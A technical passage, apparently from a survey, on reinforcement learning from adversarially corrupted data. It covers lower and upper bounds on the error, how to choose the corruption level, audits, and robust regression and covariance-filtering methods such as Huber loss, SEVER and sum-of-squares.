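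The proof again uses two environments. Each has a starting state, a good state that gives a reward of 1 at every step and a bad state that gives 0. Once the agent reaches the good or bad state, it stays there. One action, the even action, leads to the good state half of the time in both environments. When ε = 0.1, the other action leads to the good state 45 per cent of the time in the first environment and 55 per cent in the second, so the even action is best only in the first.

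In the 45 per cent environment, the adversary changes two in eleven of the other action's bad outcomes into good ones. This raises the action's apparent success rate to 55 per cent and affects at most a tenth of the episodes on average. With probability at least 1/2, these changes fit within the adversary's budget, and the learner can then only guess which environment it is in. Trying the action more often does not help, because the adversary sees each choice and alters the same fraction of its outcomes. A wrong guess lowers the chance of reaching the good state by 0.05, which reduces the expected return by 0.05/(1 − γ), or 5 when γ = 0.99, out of a maximum of about 100.

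### What changes when ε is unknown

The bounds so far apply even to a learner who knows ε. For fixed datasets without full coverage, Zhang and colleagues prove that not knowing ε causes a further loss. If a method's error vanishes on clean data as the dataset grows, then for any ε up to 1/2 there is a problem in which corruption makes its error at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/4, even though the data cover the best policy well.

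The proof uses the two-action problem from the end of the previous section. The rare action accounts for a fraction p = 0.1 of the records, and its observed mean is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the common action. With ε = 0.05, the rare action's true mean may be 0.75 or 0.25, so either action may be better by 0.25.

The data in this example may be clean, so a method that is consistent on clean data must eventually choose the rare action. If the data are corrupted, that choice loses 0.25. In general, the rare action has an observed mean of 1/2 + ε/(2p), but its true mean may be 1/2 − ε/(2p), in which case choosing it loses ε/(2p). When p = ε, every record of the rare action shows a success and every one may be false, so the loss can be 1/2.

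This is compatible with guarantees under uniform coverage, some of which do not require knowing ε. In this example ξ = 0.1, so an error bound of order ε/ξ = 0.5 allows a loss of 0.25. The conflict is with guarantees that use the relative condition number κ. If the common action is best, κ = 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and a learner who knew ε could exploit this good coverage. A learner who does not know ε cannot have both that guarantee and consistency on clean data.

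An online learner could avoid this problem by trying both actions equally often. Corrupting 5 per cent of all records could then shift the rare action's mean by at most 0.1, from 0.25 to 0.35, which is still below 0.5. Some online methods therefore need no value of ε. However, *CRIMED* (2023) shows that in bandits with unbounded corruption, the learner must know a bound on ε strictly below 1/2 to keep its accumulated loss logarithmic in the number of rounds.

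The difficulty is estimating the uncertainty. Robust estimators can often adapt to an unknown ε. *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (2024) describes a procedure for means that computes an estimate and an error ball for each ε on a grid, then takes the smallest ε whose ball shares a point with the balls of all larger values. Under mild conditions, this increases the error by at most a constant factor. But the procedure does not give the size of the error, which a pessimism bonus must cover.

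Diakonikolas and colleagues show that, for Gaussian means, an estimator that doesn't know the corrupted fraction ε can still reach an error of order √(d/n) + ε, but a valid confidence set must have a diameter of order 1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε). For a million samples in ten dimensions with ε = 0.01, these are about 0.013 and 0.76, ignoring constants. The confidence set is this wide even though the learner in their setting knows that ε is at most 0.05. With clean data, its diameter would still be about 0.29.

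### Choosing a value for ε

The two-action dataset shows the harm a wrong value can do. Suppose a cautious learner lowers each action's mean by the largest shift the assumed ε permits, then picks the action with the higher result. That shift is ε divided by the action's share of the data.

| Assumed ε | Rare action | Common action | Choice | Loss if data are clean | Loss if the rare action's true mean is 0.25 |
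|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Rare | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.49 | Rare | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.44 | Common | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 (clipped) | 0.39 | Common | 0.25 | 0 |

If the assumed corrupted fraction, ε, is too low, the learner loses its protection against corruption. If it is too high, the learner rejects good actions that the data cover poorly, however much data it has. In this example the choice changes at an assumed ε of about 0.028, so it is enough to know whether the true fraction is above or below that value. Repeating the calculation over a range of ε shows where such thresholds lie.

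The formal guarantees are stronger when the corruption is overestimated than when it is underestimated. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) analyses an online learner that relies on a guess of the total corruption. If the guess is high enough, the corruption term in the loss bound is proportional to the guess. If it is too low, only the trivial bound remains, which allows the largest possible loss in every round.

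Ye and colleagues' method gives less weight to records in poorly covered regions. When ζ is unknown, they suggest a default of order 1/√n for the method's tuning parameter. Results for online learning support this choice as long as ζ is at most of order √n. With 10,000 episodes, that is a total corruption of about 100, up to constants. The default does not protect against corruption of a constant fraction of the data, because ζ would then grow in proportion to n. They leave a full theory for unknown corruption in fixed datasets as an open problem.

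An audit can supply the missing information if someone can check records against a reliable original. In the two-action example, at least 25 of the 1,000 records must be false before the rare action stops being better. If 25 were false, a random check of about 112 records would find at least one of them with 95 per cent probability. If all 25 were among the rare action's 100 records, checking ten of those at random would give the same probability. An audit should therefore concentrate on the poorly covered pairs that most affect the decision. The other records still need a random check, because the adversary may have overwritten the rare action's failures with records of the common action.

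A small trusted subset can be worth more than a large suspect one. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, study data in which each sample has its own known probability of corruption. For the mean of bounded data, the best achievable squared error is of order

min over t of 1/N(t) + t²

where N(t) is the number of samples with a corruption probability of at most t. For action R in the 20-action example, 500 records with a corruption probability of 0.2 would give 1/500 + 0.04 = 0.042. Twenty-five fully trusted records give 1/25 = 0.04, which is about as good, up to constants.

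The same formula shows how to use provenance, the record of where each sample came from. If 100 records come from a logger with a 1 per cent error rate and 400 from one with a 30 per cent error rate, the formula gives about 0.01 for the better logger alone and about 0.09 for both together. Chaudhuri and colleagues find that discarding samples whose corruption rate is above some threshold is optimal up to constants, and that knowing the rates to within a constant factor is enough. They assume that each sample is corrupted independently. If an adversary targets rare pairs, a source's average error rate is a poor guide to the rate for those pairs, so the user needs a rate for each pair or has to divide the average by the pair's share.

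### Gaps between the lower and upper bounds

The table compares how the bounds depend on ε, leaving out all other factors. For ε = 0.01, the powers ε, √ε and ε^(1/4) are 0.01, 0.1 and about 0.32.

| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset, uniform coverage | ε | ε |
| Fixed dataset, coverage of one good policy | ε | √ε |
| The same with few relevant features and an efficient regression method | ε | ε^(1/4) |
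| Online, exploratory starting distribution, bounded false rewards | ε | √ε |
| Online, exploratory starting distribution, unbounded false rewards | ε | ε^(1/4) |

Under uniform coverage, Zhang and colleagues' upper and lower bounds match in ε, and also in d when ξ is of order 1/d. The upper bound grows with H³ and the lower bound only with H, a hundredfold difference over ten steps. When the data cover only one policy, they attribute the gap between √ε and ε partly to the pessimism bonus. In their simulation, neither of the two known bonuses stayed close to the largest error the adversary could cause at every level of coverage.

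Work from 2025 and 2026 has reduced the dependence on the number of features but has not closed the gap in ε. Tran and colleagues replace d with s, the number of features that affect rewards and transitions, and keep √ε under coverage of one policy. The regression method this requires takes too much computation in general. Using an efficient one raises the error to ε^(1/4), and the critic step still involves an optimisation problem that they know no efficient way to solve. Under uniform coverage their bound is also of order √ε, which is worse in ε than the 2021 bound but useful when there are more features than samples. They suspect that a better sparse regression method would improve this bound.

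For online learning, Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a learner can avoid a dependence on d without a starting distribution that already covers the important states. For fixed datasets, the dHε bound concerns finding a good policy. Their offline work left open whether evaluating a given policy or imitating recorded behaviour must also become harder as the dimension grows.

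## Choosing a robust regression method

### What the regression must deliver

In their offline work, Zhang and colleagues separate the regression step from the rest of the learning algorithm. They assume access to a robust regression oracle, a black-box method whose error stays bounded when an adversary replaces any fraction ε of its N samples. The clean samples follow y = φᵀw* + noise. The features φ have norm at most 1, and the noise has mean zero, light tails and scale γ, a different quantity from the discount factor that shares the letter. With high probability, the oracle's weights ŵ satisfy two guarantees:

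- With uniform coverage ξ, the parameter error ‖ŵ − w*‖ is at most of order (γ/ξ)√(poly(d)/N) + γε/ξ.
- With no condition on coverage, the mean squared prediction error E_ν[(φᵀ(ŵ − w*))²] is at most of order γ²poly(d)/N + γ²ε.

The terms in N vanish as data accumulate, but the terms in ε remain. The first guarantee limits the critic's error at every state-action pair, because no feature vector is longer than 1, while the second limits the error only on average over the data.

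In value iteration the target is r + V̂(s′), so its noise combines reward noise of scale σ with the randomness of the next state. Zhang and colleagues bound γ by σ + H. With ten steps (H = 10), negligible reward noise, ε = 0.001 and ξ = 0.05, the first guarantee bounds the error at any pair by 10 × 0.001/0.05 = 0.2, ignoring constants. The second bounds the root-mean-square error by 10√0.001, or about 0.32, which alone would allow an error of 10√(ε/ξ), or about 1.4, at a single pair.

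If rewards are known to lie between 0 and 1, least squares can already meet both guarantees with γ = H. It does so by clipping every target to the range from 0 to H and allowing only weights whose predictions stay in that range. Replacing a fraction ε of the records then changes the average squared error of any allowed fit by at most εH². The allowed fit with the lowest error on the corrupted data therefore has an average squared error on the clean data at most 2εH² above that of the best allowed fit. Apart from sampling error, this excess is the mean squared prediction error in the second guarantee.

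The first guarantee holds even without the restriction on the weights. Replacing a fraction ε of the records leaves the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance at ξ − ε or more. The bias formula for least squares then bounds the parameter error by 2Hε/(ξ − ε), which is about 0.41 in the ten-step example.

A more elaborate method is worth using if rewards have no known bound, or if the noise is much smaller than the range of the values. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, argue that the second case is common in reinforcement learning. A robot arm may need far more torque for some actions than for others, even though the outcome of each action is nearly certain. If the noise scale is 0.1 instead of 10, the oracle's error in the example falls from 0.2 to 0.002.

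### Limiting the pull of each record

The Huber loss treats small residuals like least squares and large ones more gently. For a residual u and a threshold τ, it equals

u²/2 if |u| ≤ τ, and τ|u| − τ²/2 otherwise.

The slope of the loss never exceeds τ in magnitude, so the gradient of a record's loss with respect to the weights has norm at most τ‖φ‖, where φ is the record's feature vector. Minimising the sum of these losses is a convex problem, which standard software solves quickly.

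In the earlier dataset of 99 clean points at (0.1, 0.1) and one false point at (1, −1), least squares gives a slope of about −0.005 instead of 1. With τ = 0.1, the clean points pull a slope w upwards with strength 99 × 0.1 × 0.1(1 − w) = 0.99(1 − w), and the false point pulls it downwards with strength 0.1. These pulls balance at w ≈ 0.90. Moving the false target from −1 to −1,000 would not change this slope.

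Least absolute deviations minimises Σᵢ|yᵢ − φᵢᵀw| and needs no threshold. With one feature, the solution is the weighted median of the ratios yᵢ/φᵢ, with weights |φᵢ|. The clean points have a total weight of 9.9 and the false point has a weight of 1, so the slope is exactly 1.

Least absolute deviations and the Huber loss both still give a record with large features a large influence. If the clean points are at (0.01, 0.01), their total weight is 0.99, which is less than the false point's weight. Least absolute deviations then gives a slope of −1, and the Huber loss with τ = 0.1 gives −0.98, the same as least squares. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2021) therefore removes records with suspicious features before applying either loss.

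The error bounds require the clean features to have mean zero, identity covariance and bounded fourth moments. If the features also have k bounded moments and the noise is independent of them, the Huber estimate has a parameter error of order σε^(1−1/k), where σ is the noise's standard deviation. For Gaussian features, the error is of order σε√log(1/ε). The bound for least absolute deviations is of the order of the average noise size and does not shrink as ε decreases, though a further processing step improves it.

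Pensia and colleagues require a threshold τ large enough that clean noise rarely exceeds τ/2. When the variance is finite, a threshold of order σ/√ε meets this requirement. A threshold that is too small also biases the estimate on clean data, because a critic must estimate the mean and a small threshold moves the estimate towards the median. Suppose the warehouse robot works on a charged battery in ten first-step records, and the battery ends charged in six and low in four. The targets are then six 2s and four 1.2s, with a mean of 1.68. The Huber loss gives 1.93 with τ = 0.1 and the correct mean with τ = 0.5, while least absolute deviations gives 2. The error can be larger when rewards are rare. If an action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, its mean is 1, but least absolute deviations would estimate 0.

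### Discarding suspicious records

Least trimmed squares looks for the weights and the subset of (1 − ε)N records that together give the smallest sum of squared residuals. In both versions of the 100-point example, dropping one record this way recovers a slope of exactly 1. But the search is combinatorial, with about 10²³ ways to drop 10 records out of 1,000.

The usual shortcut alternates between fitting the weights and dropping the records with the largest residuals. With the clean points at (0.1, 0.1), the false point has the largest residual under the first fit, so the method drops it and finds the correct slope. With the clean points at (0.01, 0.01), the false point's residual is slightly smaller than every clean point's, so the method drops a clean point, refits and drops a clean point again. After filtering the features, Pensia and colleagues obtain an error of order σε^(1/2−1/m) for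 trimmed squares when the noise has m bounded moments.

SEVER, an algorithm that Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, introduced for machine learning in general, looks at gradients instead of residuals. For linear regression it works as follows:

1. Fit least squares to the remaining records.
2. Compute each record's gradient φᵢ(φᵢᵀw − yᵢ) and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these centred gradients vary most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix that contains them.
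4. Score each record by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
5. Stop if the average score is below a preset limit. Otherwise draw a cutoff at random between zero and the highest score, drop every record that reaches it, and return to step 1.

A gradient is a residual multiplied by the features, so a record with high leverage can have a large gradient even when its residual is small. In the version with clean points at (0.01, 0.01), the false point's gradient is 0.0196, while each clean point's gradient has a magnitude of 0.0002. The false point's score is about 9,800 times as high. If the preset limit is low enough to trigger a removal, SEVER drops the false point and almost certainly keeps the others.

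Each round of SEVER runs one ordinary fit and computes one singular vector. The method does not require the value of ε, but it does require a bound on the variance of the clean gradients. This bound must hold at every candidate w, including bad ones, so it depends on the range of the predictions as well as on the noise.

SEVER's guarantee is weaker than the oracle's. Under uniform coverage, Diakonikolas and colleagues bound the excess loss by order εg²/ξ, where g² bounds the gradient variance. This implies a parameter error of order g√ε/ξ. With ε = 0.001, ξ = 0.05 and g = 1, g√ε/ξ is 0.63, whereas ε/ξ is 0.02. In their policy-gradient work, Zhang and colleagues apply SEVER without assuming uniform coverage and obtain a mean squared error of order √ε, compared with order ε for the oracle. Their bound holds even when false rewards are unbounded, as long as ε is below a fixed constant.

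Diakonikolas and colleagues report that SEVER also reduced test error on real data. On a drug-design regression task with 10 per cent corruption, its error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for other methods and 1.23 on uncorrupted data.

### Sum-of-squares regression

Klivans, Kothari and Meka (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression*, turn the search over subsets into a problem solvable in polynomial time. They start with three sets of unknowns: a 0-or-1 label for each record, a hypothetical clean dataset that must agree with the recorded one wherever the label is 1, and a weight vector w. The aim is to minimise the squared error of w on the hypothetical data. Solving this initial problem exactly is intractable in general.

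The algorithm instead computes a pseudo-distribution over solutions, which is a list of averages of low-degree polynomials in the unknowns. These averages need not come from a real probability distribution, but they satisfy every inequality that has a short sum-of-squares proof, which writes the difference between the two sides in terms of squared polynomials. The error bound has such a proof, so it also holds for the pseudo-distribution, and the algorithm returns its average of w.

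The proof requires hypercontractive features. For moments of order four, this means that a constant C exists such that, for every direction v,

E[(vᵀφ)⁴] ≤ C² (E[(vᵀφ)²])²

The hypercontractivity condition rules out directions in which the features are nearly always zero but occasionally large. The ratio of the fourth moment to the squared second moment is 3 for a centred Gaussian, but 0.01/0.0001 = 100 for a feature that equals 1 in one per cent of records and 0 in the rest. The algorithm needs certifiable hypercontractivity, which means that the inequality bounding this ratio must have a short sum-of-squares proof.

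Klivans and colleagues bound the excess squared error by order ε^(1−2/k) when the features are certifiably hypercontractive up to order k and the targets are bounded. Bakshi and Prasad (2020), in *Robust Linear Regression*, improve this by adding constraints to the program. The constraints require the gradient of the squared error to be zero at the solution and limit how strongly the higher moments of the noise and the features may be related. The excess squared error falls to order ε^(2−2/k) if the noise is independent of the features and ε^(2−4/k) if it is not, and no method can improve on either power. With ε = 0.01 and k = 4, the power of ε falls from 0.1 to 0.001 if the noise is independent and to 0.01 if it is not.

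These methods require too many samples and too much computation for most datasets. Bakshi and Prasad's algorithm needs (d log d)^O(k) samples and N^O(k) time. For 20 features and k = 4, (d log d)⁴ is already about 13 million, and the constant hidden in the exponent may raise it further. Both algorithms also take ε as an input.

### Regression with arbitrary features

Chen and colleagues remove the conditions on the features by assuming a weaker adversary. The features may be any vectors of norm at most 1, but the adversary cannot change them. Each target is randomly selected for corruption with probability ε, and the adversary may replace the selected targets with any values. The noise in the clean targets may depend on the features, as long as it has mean zero and light tails of scale σ for every feature vector.

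Their algorithm alternates between two steps, as trimmed squares does. With w fixed, it gives each record a weight between 0 and 1 to minimise the weighted squared error. It then refits w using those weights. Unlike trimmed squares, it requires the weighted data to keep about 1 − ε of the original variance in every feature direction. The clean records meet this constraint because random corruption reduces their number about equally in every direction. The constraint prevents the algorithm from discarding all records of a rare action because they fit badly, as ordinary trimming might.

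As the amount of data grows, the root-mean-square error falls to order εσ√log(1/ε), regardless of the range of the predictions. With ε = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, this expression is about 0.009. The alternating method works for ε below 1/3, and a sum-of-squares version works up to 1/2. Both run in polynomial time and need an upper bound on ε.

Chen and colleagues also prove that no convex loss, including the Huber loss and least absolute deviations, can match this result in general. In their example, nearly all records have a small feature and a few have a large one. The adversary shifts the targets of the common records, which causes a small prediction error on those records but a large one on the rare records. If predictions range up to R, the mean squared error is at least of order ε³Rσ. Ignoring constants, this exceeds the unavoidable ε²σ² only if R/σ is greater than 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, this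 weakness of the Huber loss matters only if the values span more than 100 times the noise.

The table gives the root-mean-square prediction error that remains with unlimited data. It omits noise scales and other constants except where shown.

| Method | Clean features | Noise | Error | Running time | Required input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, clipped targets | Norm at most 1 | Bounded targets | H√ε | One convex problem | Range of rewards |
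| Huber loss after filtering (Pensia and colleagues) | Identity covariance, k moments | Independent of features | ε^(1−1/k) | Filter and one convex problem | Noise scale; ε for the filter |
| Least absolute deviations after filtering (Pensia and colleagues) | Identity covariance, 4 moments | May depend on features | Constant | Filter and one convex problem | ε for the filter |
| Trimmed squares after filtering (Pensia and colleagues) | Identity covariance, 4 moments | Independent, m moments | ε^(1/2−1/m) | Filter and repeated fits; fast in practice | ε |
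| SEVER (Zhang and colleagues) | Norm at most 1 | Finite variance | ε^(1/4) | One fit and one singular vector per round | Gradient variance |
| Sum of squares (Klivans and colleagues) | Certifiably hypercontractive | k moments, bounded targets | ε^(1/2−1/k) | Polynomial for fixed k | ε |
| Sum of squares (Bakshi and Prasad) | Certifiably hypercontractive | Independent / arbitrary | ε^(1−1/k) / ε^(1−2/k) | N^O(k) | ε |
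| Constrained reweighting (Chen and colleagues) | Norm at most 1, never corrupted | Light tails, may depend on features | ε√log(1/ε) | Polynomial | Upper bound on ε |

For bounded rewards, clipping followed by least squares is a sensible baseline, and a Huber loss whose threshold covers the ordinary spread of the targets takes little more computation. If rewards are unbounded or features may be corrupted, SEVER is the most practical choice in the table. Constrained reweighting suits random sensor faults in a nearly deterministic environment, where it improves most on clipping.

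### Whether reinforcement learning data meet the assumptions

Zhang and colleagues say guarantees like their oracle's are common in robust statistics, citing Bakshi and Prasad, Pensia and colleagues, and Klivans and colleagues. In all three papers, the features must satisfy assumptions that the oracle's definition omits.

The second guarantee cannot hold in general with γ equal to the true noise scale. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample in which a fraction ε of the records have feature 1 and the rest have feature 0. The true weight is either R or −R, and there is no noise. An adversary who chooses which records to corrupt can falsify the targets of all the records with feature 1, which are the only informative ones. The mean squared error is then at least of order εR², whereas the oracle's guarantee requires it to be zero. The same bound holds if the corrupted records are chosen at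 random but the adversary can change their features.

The counterexample does not affect how Zhang and colleagues use the guarantee. They set γ to σ + H, which is at least as large as the range of the values, so γ²ε already allows an error of order εR². However, under strong contamination and without good coverage, no regression method can replace the range with the noise scale in that bound for every problem.

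Uniform coverage helps by limiting the fourth-moment ratio to at most 1/ξ, though the ratio can still be far above the Gaussian value of 3. In a tabular problem with 100 state-action pairs, for example, it is at least 100 for the rarest pair. The bound holds because, for a unit vector v, the projection vᵀφ lies between −1 and 1. Its fourth power is therefore at most its square, so the ratio is at most 1/E[(vᵀφ)²] ≤ 1/ξ. These steps also have short sum-of-squares proofs, so the features are certifiably hypercontractive. The algorithm of Klivans and colleagues tolerates corruption up to a constant divided by C², which here means ε up to a constant times ξ.

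If we carry the same constant through Bakshi and Prasad's argument, the parameter error appears to be of order γ(ε/ξ)^(1−1/k), although they assume centred features. As k grows, this error approaches the oracle's γε/ξ, but the number of samples and the running time grow rapidly.

Noise in a regression target usually depends on the state and action. In the robot example, the first-step target is random only when the robot works on a charged battery. Bakshi and Prasad's faster rate allows some dependence if the noise is not concentrated where a feature is large. Their condition compares the average of the product of the noise and feature moments with the product of their averages. If the noisy state-action pair makes up 40 per cent of the records, the average of the product is 2.5 times the product of the averages, which only changes a constant. If the pair makes up 1 per cent, the factor is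 100, and it is safer to assume the slower rate for arbitrary noise.

Another remedy is to divide each record's residual by its own noise scale before applying the Huber loss, as Tani and Futami (2026) do in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*. A larger scale reduces the record's influence. The scale is at least as large as a bound on the noise in that round, and it increases when earlier data cover the chosen action poorly or the total corruption is large. They developed the method for one-step problems. Each update takes constant time and does not require refitting to all past data.

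Most of these guarantees also assume independent records, but successive steps of one trajectory are dependent. *RobustLDS* (Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi, 2026) adapts trimmed squares to a single trajectory of a linear system, x_{t+1} = Ax_t + noise. A corrupted state spoils the transitions into and out of it, so the objective keeps a transition only if it keeps both states. The method replaces the 0-or-1 choice of whether to keep each state with a continuous weight, and alternates between estimating A and choosing the outliers. It assumes the number of outliers is known. The trimmed estimators worked well on synthetic data, but the paper's error bound is for a different estimator, which fits a separate shift to each transition to absorb the corruption and penalises the summed size of these shifts. The bound assumes a stable system and an adversary who chooses which time steps to corrupt without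 seeing the data. Its corruption term is of order √(nε) for n state variables, where √(nε) is about 0.3 for ten variables and ε = 0.01.

Tran and colleagues object to the poly(d)/N term in the second guarantee. They say the term's constant grows as the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance shrinks, so the fast rate fails when coverage is poor. They give 1/√N as the best possible rate for such data.

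Results from Chen and colleagues support the objection for corrupted data but not for clean data with few features. With clean data, they bound the mean squared error at the recorded features by the smaller of σ²d/N and Rσ/√N, up to constants, neither of which contains an eigenvalue. With corrupted targets, the bound has two more terms, one of order √ε·R²·√(log d/N) and another that shrinks still more slowly, and they give an example in which extra terms are unavoidable. For ε = 0.01, σ = 1, R = 10, 100 features and a million records, each of the two terms contributes about 0.15 to the root-mean-square error, compared with a limit of about 0.02 with unlimited data. The extra terms do not change that limit, but a learner may need far more data to reach it than the 1/N rate suggests.

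### More features than records

If d exceeds N, a bound that contains poly(d)/N is too large to be useful. Tran and colleagues assume that only s of the d weights are non-zero and that every feature coordinate lies between −1 and 1. They analyse three regression methods for this sparse case.

The first requires uniform coverage and runs in polynomial time. The sum of its absolute errors over all coordinates is at most of order

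(σ + ‖w*‖₁)(s log d/(ξ√N) + s√ε/ξ)

where ‖w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute true weights. The dimension appears only in a logarithm, but the error grows with √ε instead of ε.

The other two methods do not need uniform coverage. The exact estimator has a mean squared error of order σ‖w*‖₂√s·log d/√N + σ²ε, which matches the oracle's dependence on ε. Computing it requires finding the best subset of features, which is NP-hard. There are about 8 × 10¹² ways to choose 5 features out of 1,000.

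The efficient estimator avoids this search, and its mean squared error is of order

‖w*‖₁(‖w*‖₁ + σ)(√(log d/N) + √ε)

For ε = 0.01, the factor that depends on ε rises from 0.01 to 0.1. It also multiplies a quantity that depends on the size of the weights instead of the noise variance, so the bound stays positive even without noise. Tran and colleagues allow ‖w*‖₁ to be as large as H in a value fit. With ‖w*‖₁ = 10, a noise scale of 1 and unlimited data, the root-mean-square error bound is about 3.3, compared with 0.1 for the exact estimator. In a ten-step problem whose values lie between 0 and 10, an error of 3.3 is too large to rank most actions.

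## Handling corrupted features: robust covariance estimation, filtering and truncation

A robust loss limits the influence of each record's residual but not of its features. In the 100-point example, 99 clean points at (0.1, 0.1) imply a slope of 1, and the Huber loss with τ = 0.1 gave a slope of 0.90 when the last point was (1, −1). If an adversary moves that point to (10, −10), its residual still counts for at most 0.1, but the feature multiplies this by 10, so the point can pull the slope down with a strength of 1. The clean points together can pull it up with a strength of at most 99 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. The slope therefore falls to about −0.99, and the fitted line passes almost through the corrupted point.

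Limiting the feature alone does not help either. If we clip the false feature to 0.2 and leave its target at −10, least squares gives a slope of (0.99 − 2)/(0.99 + 0.04), or about −0.98. With both the clipped feature and the Huber loss, the false point's pull is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the slope is about 0.98.

A false state or action can do harm even though the feature map is a known function and the resulting feature vector must lie within its range. Dividing every feature in the example by 10 puts the clean points at 0.01 and the false one at 1. All the features then satisfy the usual norm limit of 1, but the predictions are just as wrong. The harm depends on how large a feature is compared with the clean data in the same direction, and measuring that requires the feature covariance.

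### Whitening and filtering before the fit

The standard procedure has five steps:

1. Split the records at random into two halves.
2. Estimate the feature covariance Σ on the first half with a method that tolerates outliers.
3. Whiten the second half by replacing each φ with x = Σ̂^(−1/2)φ, so that the clean data have a variance of about 1 in every direction.
4. Filter out points that inflate the variance in some direction.
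5. Fit a robust regression to the remaining points, and multiply the resulting weights by Σ̂^(−1/2) to return to the original features.

When Σ̂ is accurate, the length of the weight error in whitened coordinates equals the root-mean-square prediction error on clean data. If this error is e, the prediction error at a single state-action pair can be up to e/√ξ.

The split keeps the whitening matrix from depending on the points it rescales, but the halves are not fully independent because a strong adversary sees both. Pensia and colleagues face the same problem with a related two-stage estimator, and it increases the sampling term in their bound by a factor of √log(dN).

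The filter in step 4 uses the same loop as SEVER, but on the whitened features x instead of the gradients. Each round finds the direction v in which the remaining points have the largest variance, gives each point the score (vᵀx)², and removes each point with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score. The filter stops when the variance along v is close enough to 1.

In the example with the false point at (10, −10), the median feature size of 0.1 is a robust estimate of scale. Whitening with it puts the clean points at 1 and the false point at 100, so the average squared feature is about 101 instead of 1. The filter always removes the false point and removes each clean point with probability 1/10,000. Any of the regression methods then finds a slope of 1.

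### Why outliers cannot hide from the filter

The proof uses the fact that false points must inflate a variance to move the estimate. Suppose a fraction ε of the points is false and these points add λ to the variance along a direction v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of |vᵀx| over the false points, divided by the total number of points, is at most √(ελ). The false points therefore contribute at most τ√(ελ) to the gradient of the Huber loss along v. The clean points contribute an opposing gradient proportional to the error in the weights, so the error is also of order τ√(ελ). With ε = 0.01, an adversary must add about 100 to a variance that should be 1 to cause an error of order τ.

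While the variance is far too large, the false points account for more than half of the total score, so each round removes more false points than clean ones on average. At most εN points are false, so the filter removes at most about εN clean points.

How small the filter can make λ depends on the clean data. Pensia and colleagues require the clean data to be stable, meaning that deleting any small fraction of the points barely changes their mean or covariance. If the features have k bounded moments, deleting a fraction ε changes a variance by at most order ε^(1−2/k), and the filter can reduce λ to that order. Substituting this value into τ√(ελ) gives τε^(1−1/k), which is their rate for the filtered Huber estimator. For k = 4 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.032τ.

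That rate requires knowing the covariance. If the user knows only that every variance lies between 1/2 and 2, a variance of 1.5 is not evidence of corruption, so λ stays constant and the error is of order √ε, or 0.1τ in the same example. Pensia and colleagues prove this weaker rate for the filtered Huber estimator. They also cite a lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages and include most known efficient methods. When the covariance is unknown, these algorithms need about d² samples (a million for 1,000 features) to improve on √ε, even with Gaussian features. Achieving the √ε rate takes only about d log d samples.

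They also show that the error does not depend on ε if an adversary falsifies only the features and each target still follows the true weights at the false features. This result is of limited use in reinforcement learning, because altering a recorded state does not produce such data. The record keeps the original state's reward and next state.

The assumption that features have mean zero is also a problem. Pensia and colleagues subtract records in pairs to make the noise symmetric, which also removes any mean from the features. One corrupted record corrupts its whole pair, so the corrupted fraction can double. In a tabular problem, the coordinates of every feature vector sum to 1, so adding a constant to all the weights does not change the predicted difference between any two records. The fit then determines how much better one action is than another, but the overall level of the values needs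 a separate estimate.

In simulations with 200 records and 40 features, Pensia and colleagues corrupted the responses in 20 records and also set every feature to 10 in ten of them. The true weight vector had length 1. Over 50,000 runs, least squares had errors of 18 to 150, and trimmed squares without a filter had errors of up to 16. Using the filter to remove 30 points before fitting substantially improved both trimmed squares and the Huber fit. This attack was easy to detect because the false feature vectors had a length of about 63, compared with about 4 for a typical clean one.

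### A version for learning from preferences

Nika, Mandal and colleagues use the whole procedure in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Instead of rewards, each record in their data holds two trajectories and, for each agent, a label showing which one it prefers. The regression features are the difference between the two trajectories' summed features. The method estimates the covariance of these differences on one half of the data with a sum-of-squares algorithm from 2025, then whitens and filters the other half. Finally, it applies a logistic version of trimmed squares, which stops refitting when the likelihood improves by less than a preset amount.

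The error bound for the reward weights is of order ε/ξ times a factor larger than e^H, where ξ now measures the coverage of the feature differences. For H = 10, ε = 0.001 and ξ = 0.05, the bound exceeds 440, ignoring constants. With 100 features, any two permitted weight vectors are at most about 63 apart, so the bound is uninformative. The bound also requires about three billion comparisons.

Fitting numerical targets avoids the exponential factor. For that step, Nika and colleagues assume the black-box oracle of Zhang and colleagues without specifying a method. Replacing the logistic loss in their recipe with a squared or Huber loss would be a natural way to build the oracle, but its guarantee would depend on the moment conditions that Pensia and colleagues require.

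### Estimating the covariance

Step 2 of the procedure cannot use the ordinary sample covariance, because, as *Fast and Robust* (2025) notes, a single outlier can distort its eigenvalues and eigenvectors without limit. A robust substitute may offer one of two guarantees. An additive guarantee bounds the error of the variance in every direction by the same amount η. A relative guarantee bounds it by a fraction δ of the true variance:

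(1 − δ)Σ ⪯ Σ̂ ⪯ (1 + δ)Σ

where A ⪯ B means that vᵀAv ≤ vᵀBv for every v.

The difference between additive and relative error matters most in poorly covered directions. Suppose the clean data have a variance of 0.25 in one direction and 0.01 in another. An additive error of 0.02 is harmless in the first direction, but in the second it allows any estimate from 0 to 0.03. If the estimate is 0.001, whitening stretches the clean points until their variance is 10, and the filter deletes genuine records from the direction that has the fewest. If it is 0.03, outliers in that direction look smaller than they are. With a relative error of at most 1/2, the second estimate is between 0.005 and 0.015, and the whitened variance is between 0.67 and 2.

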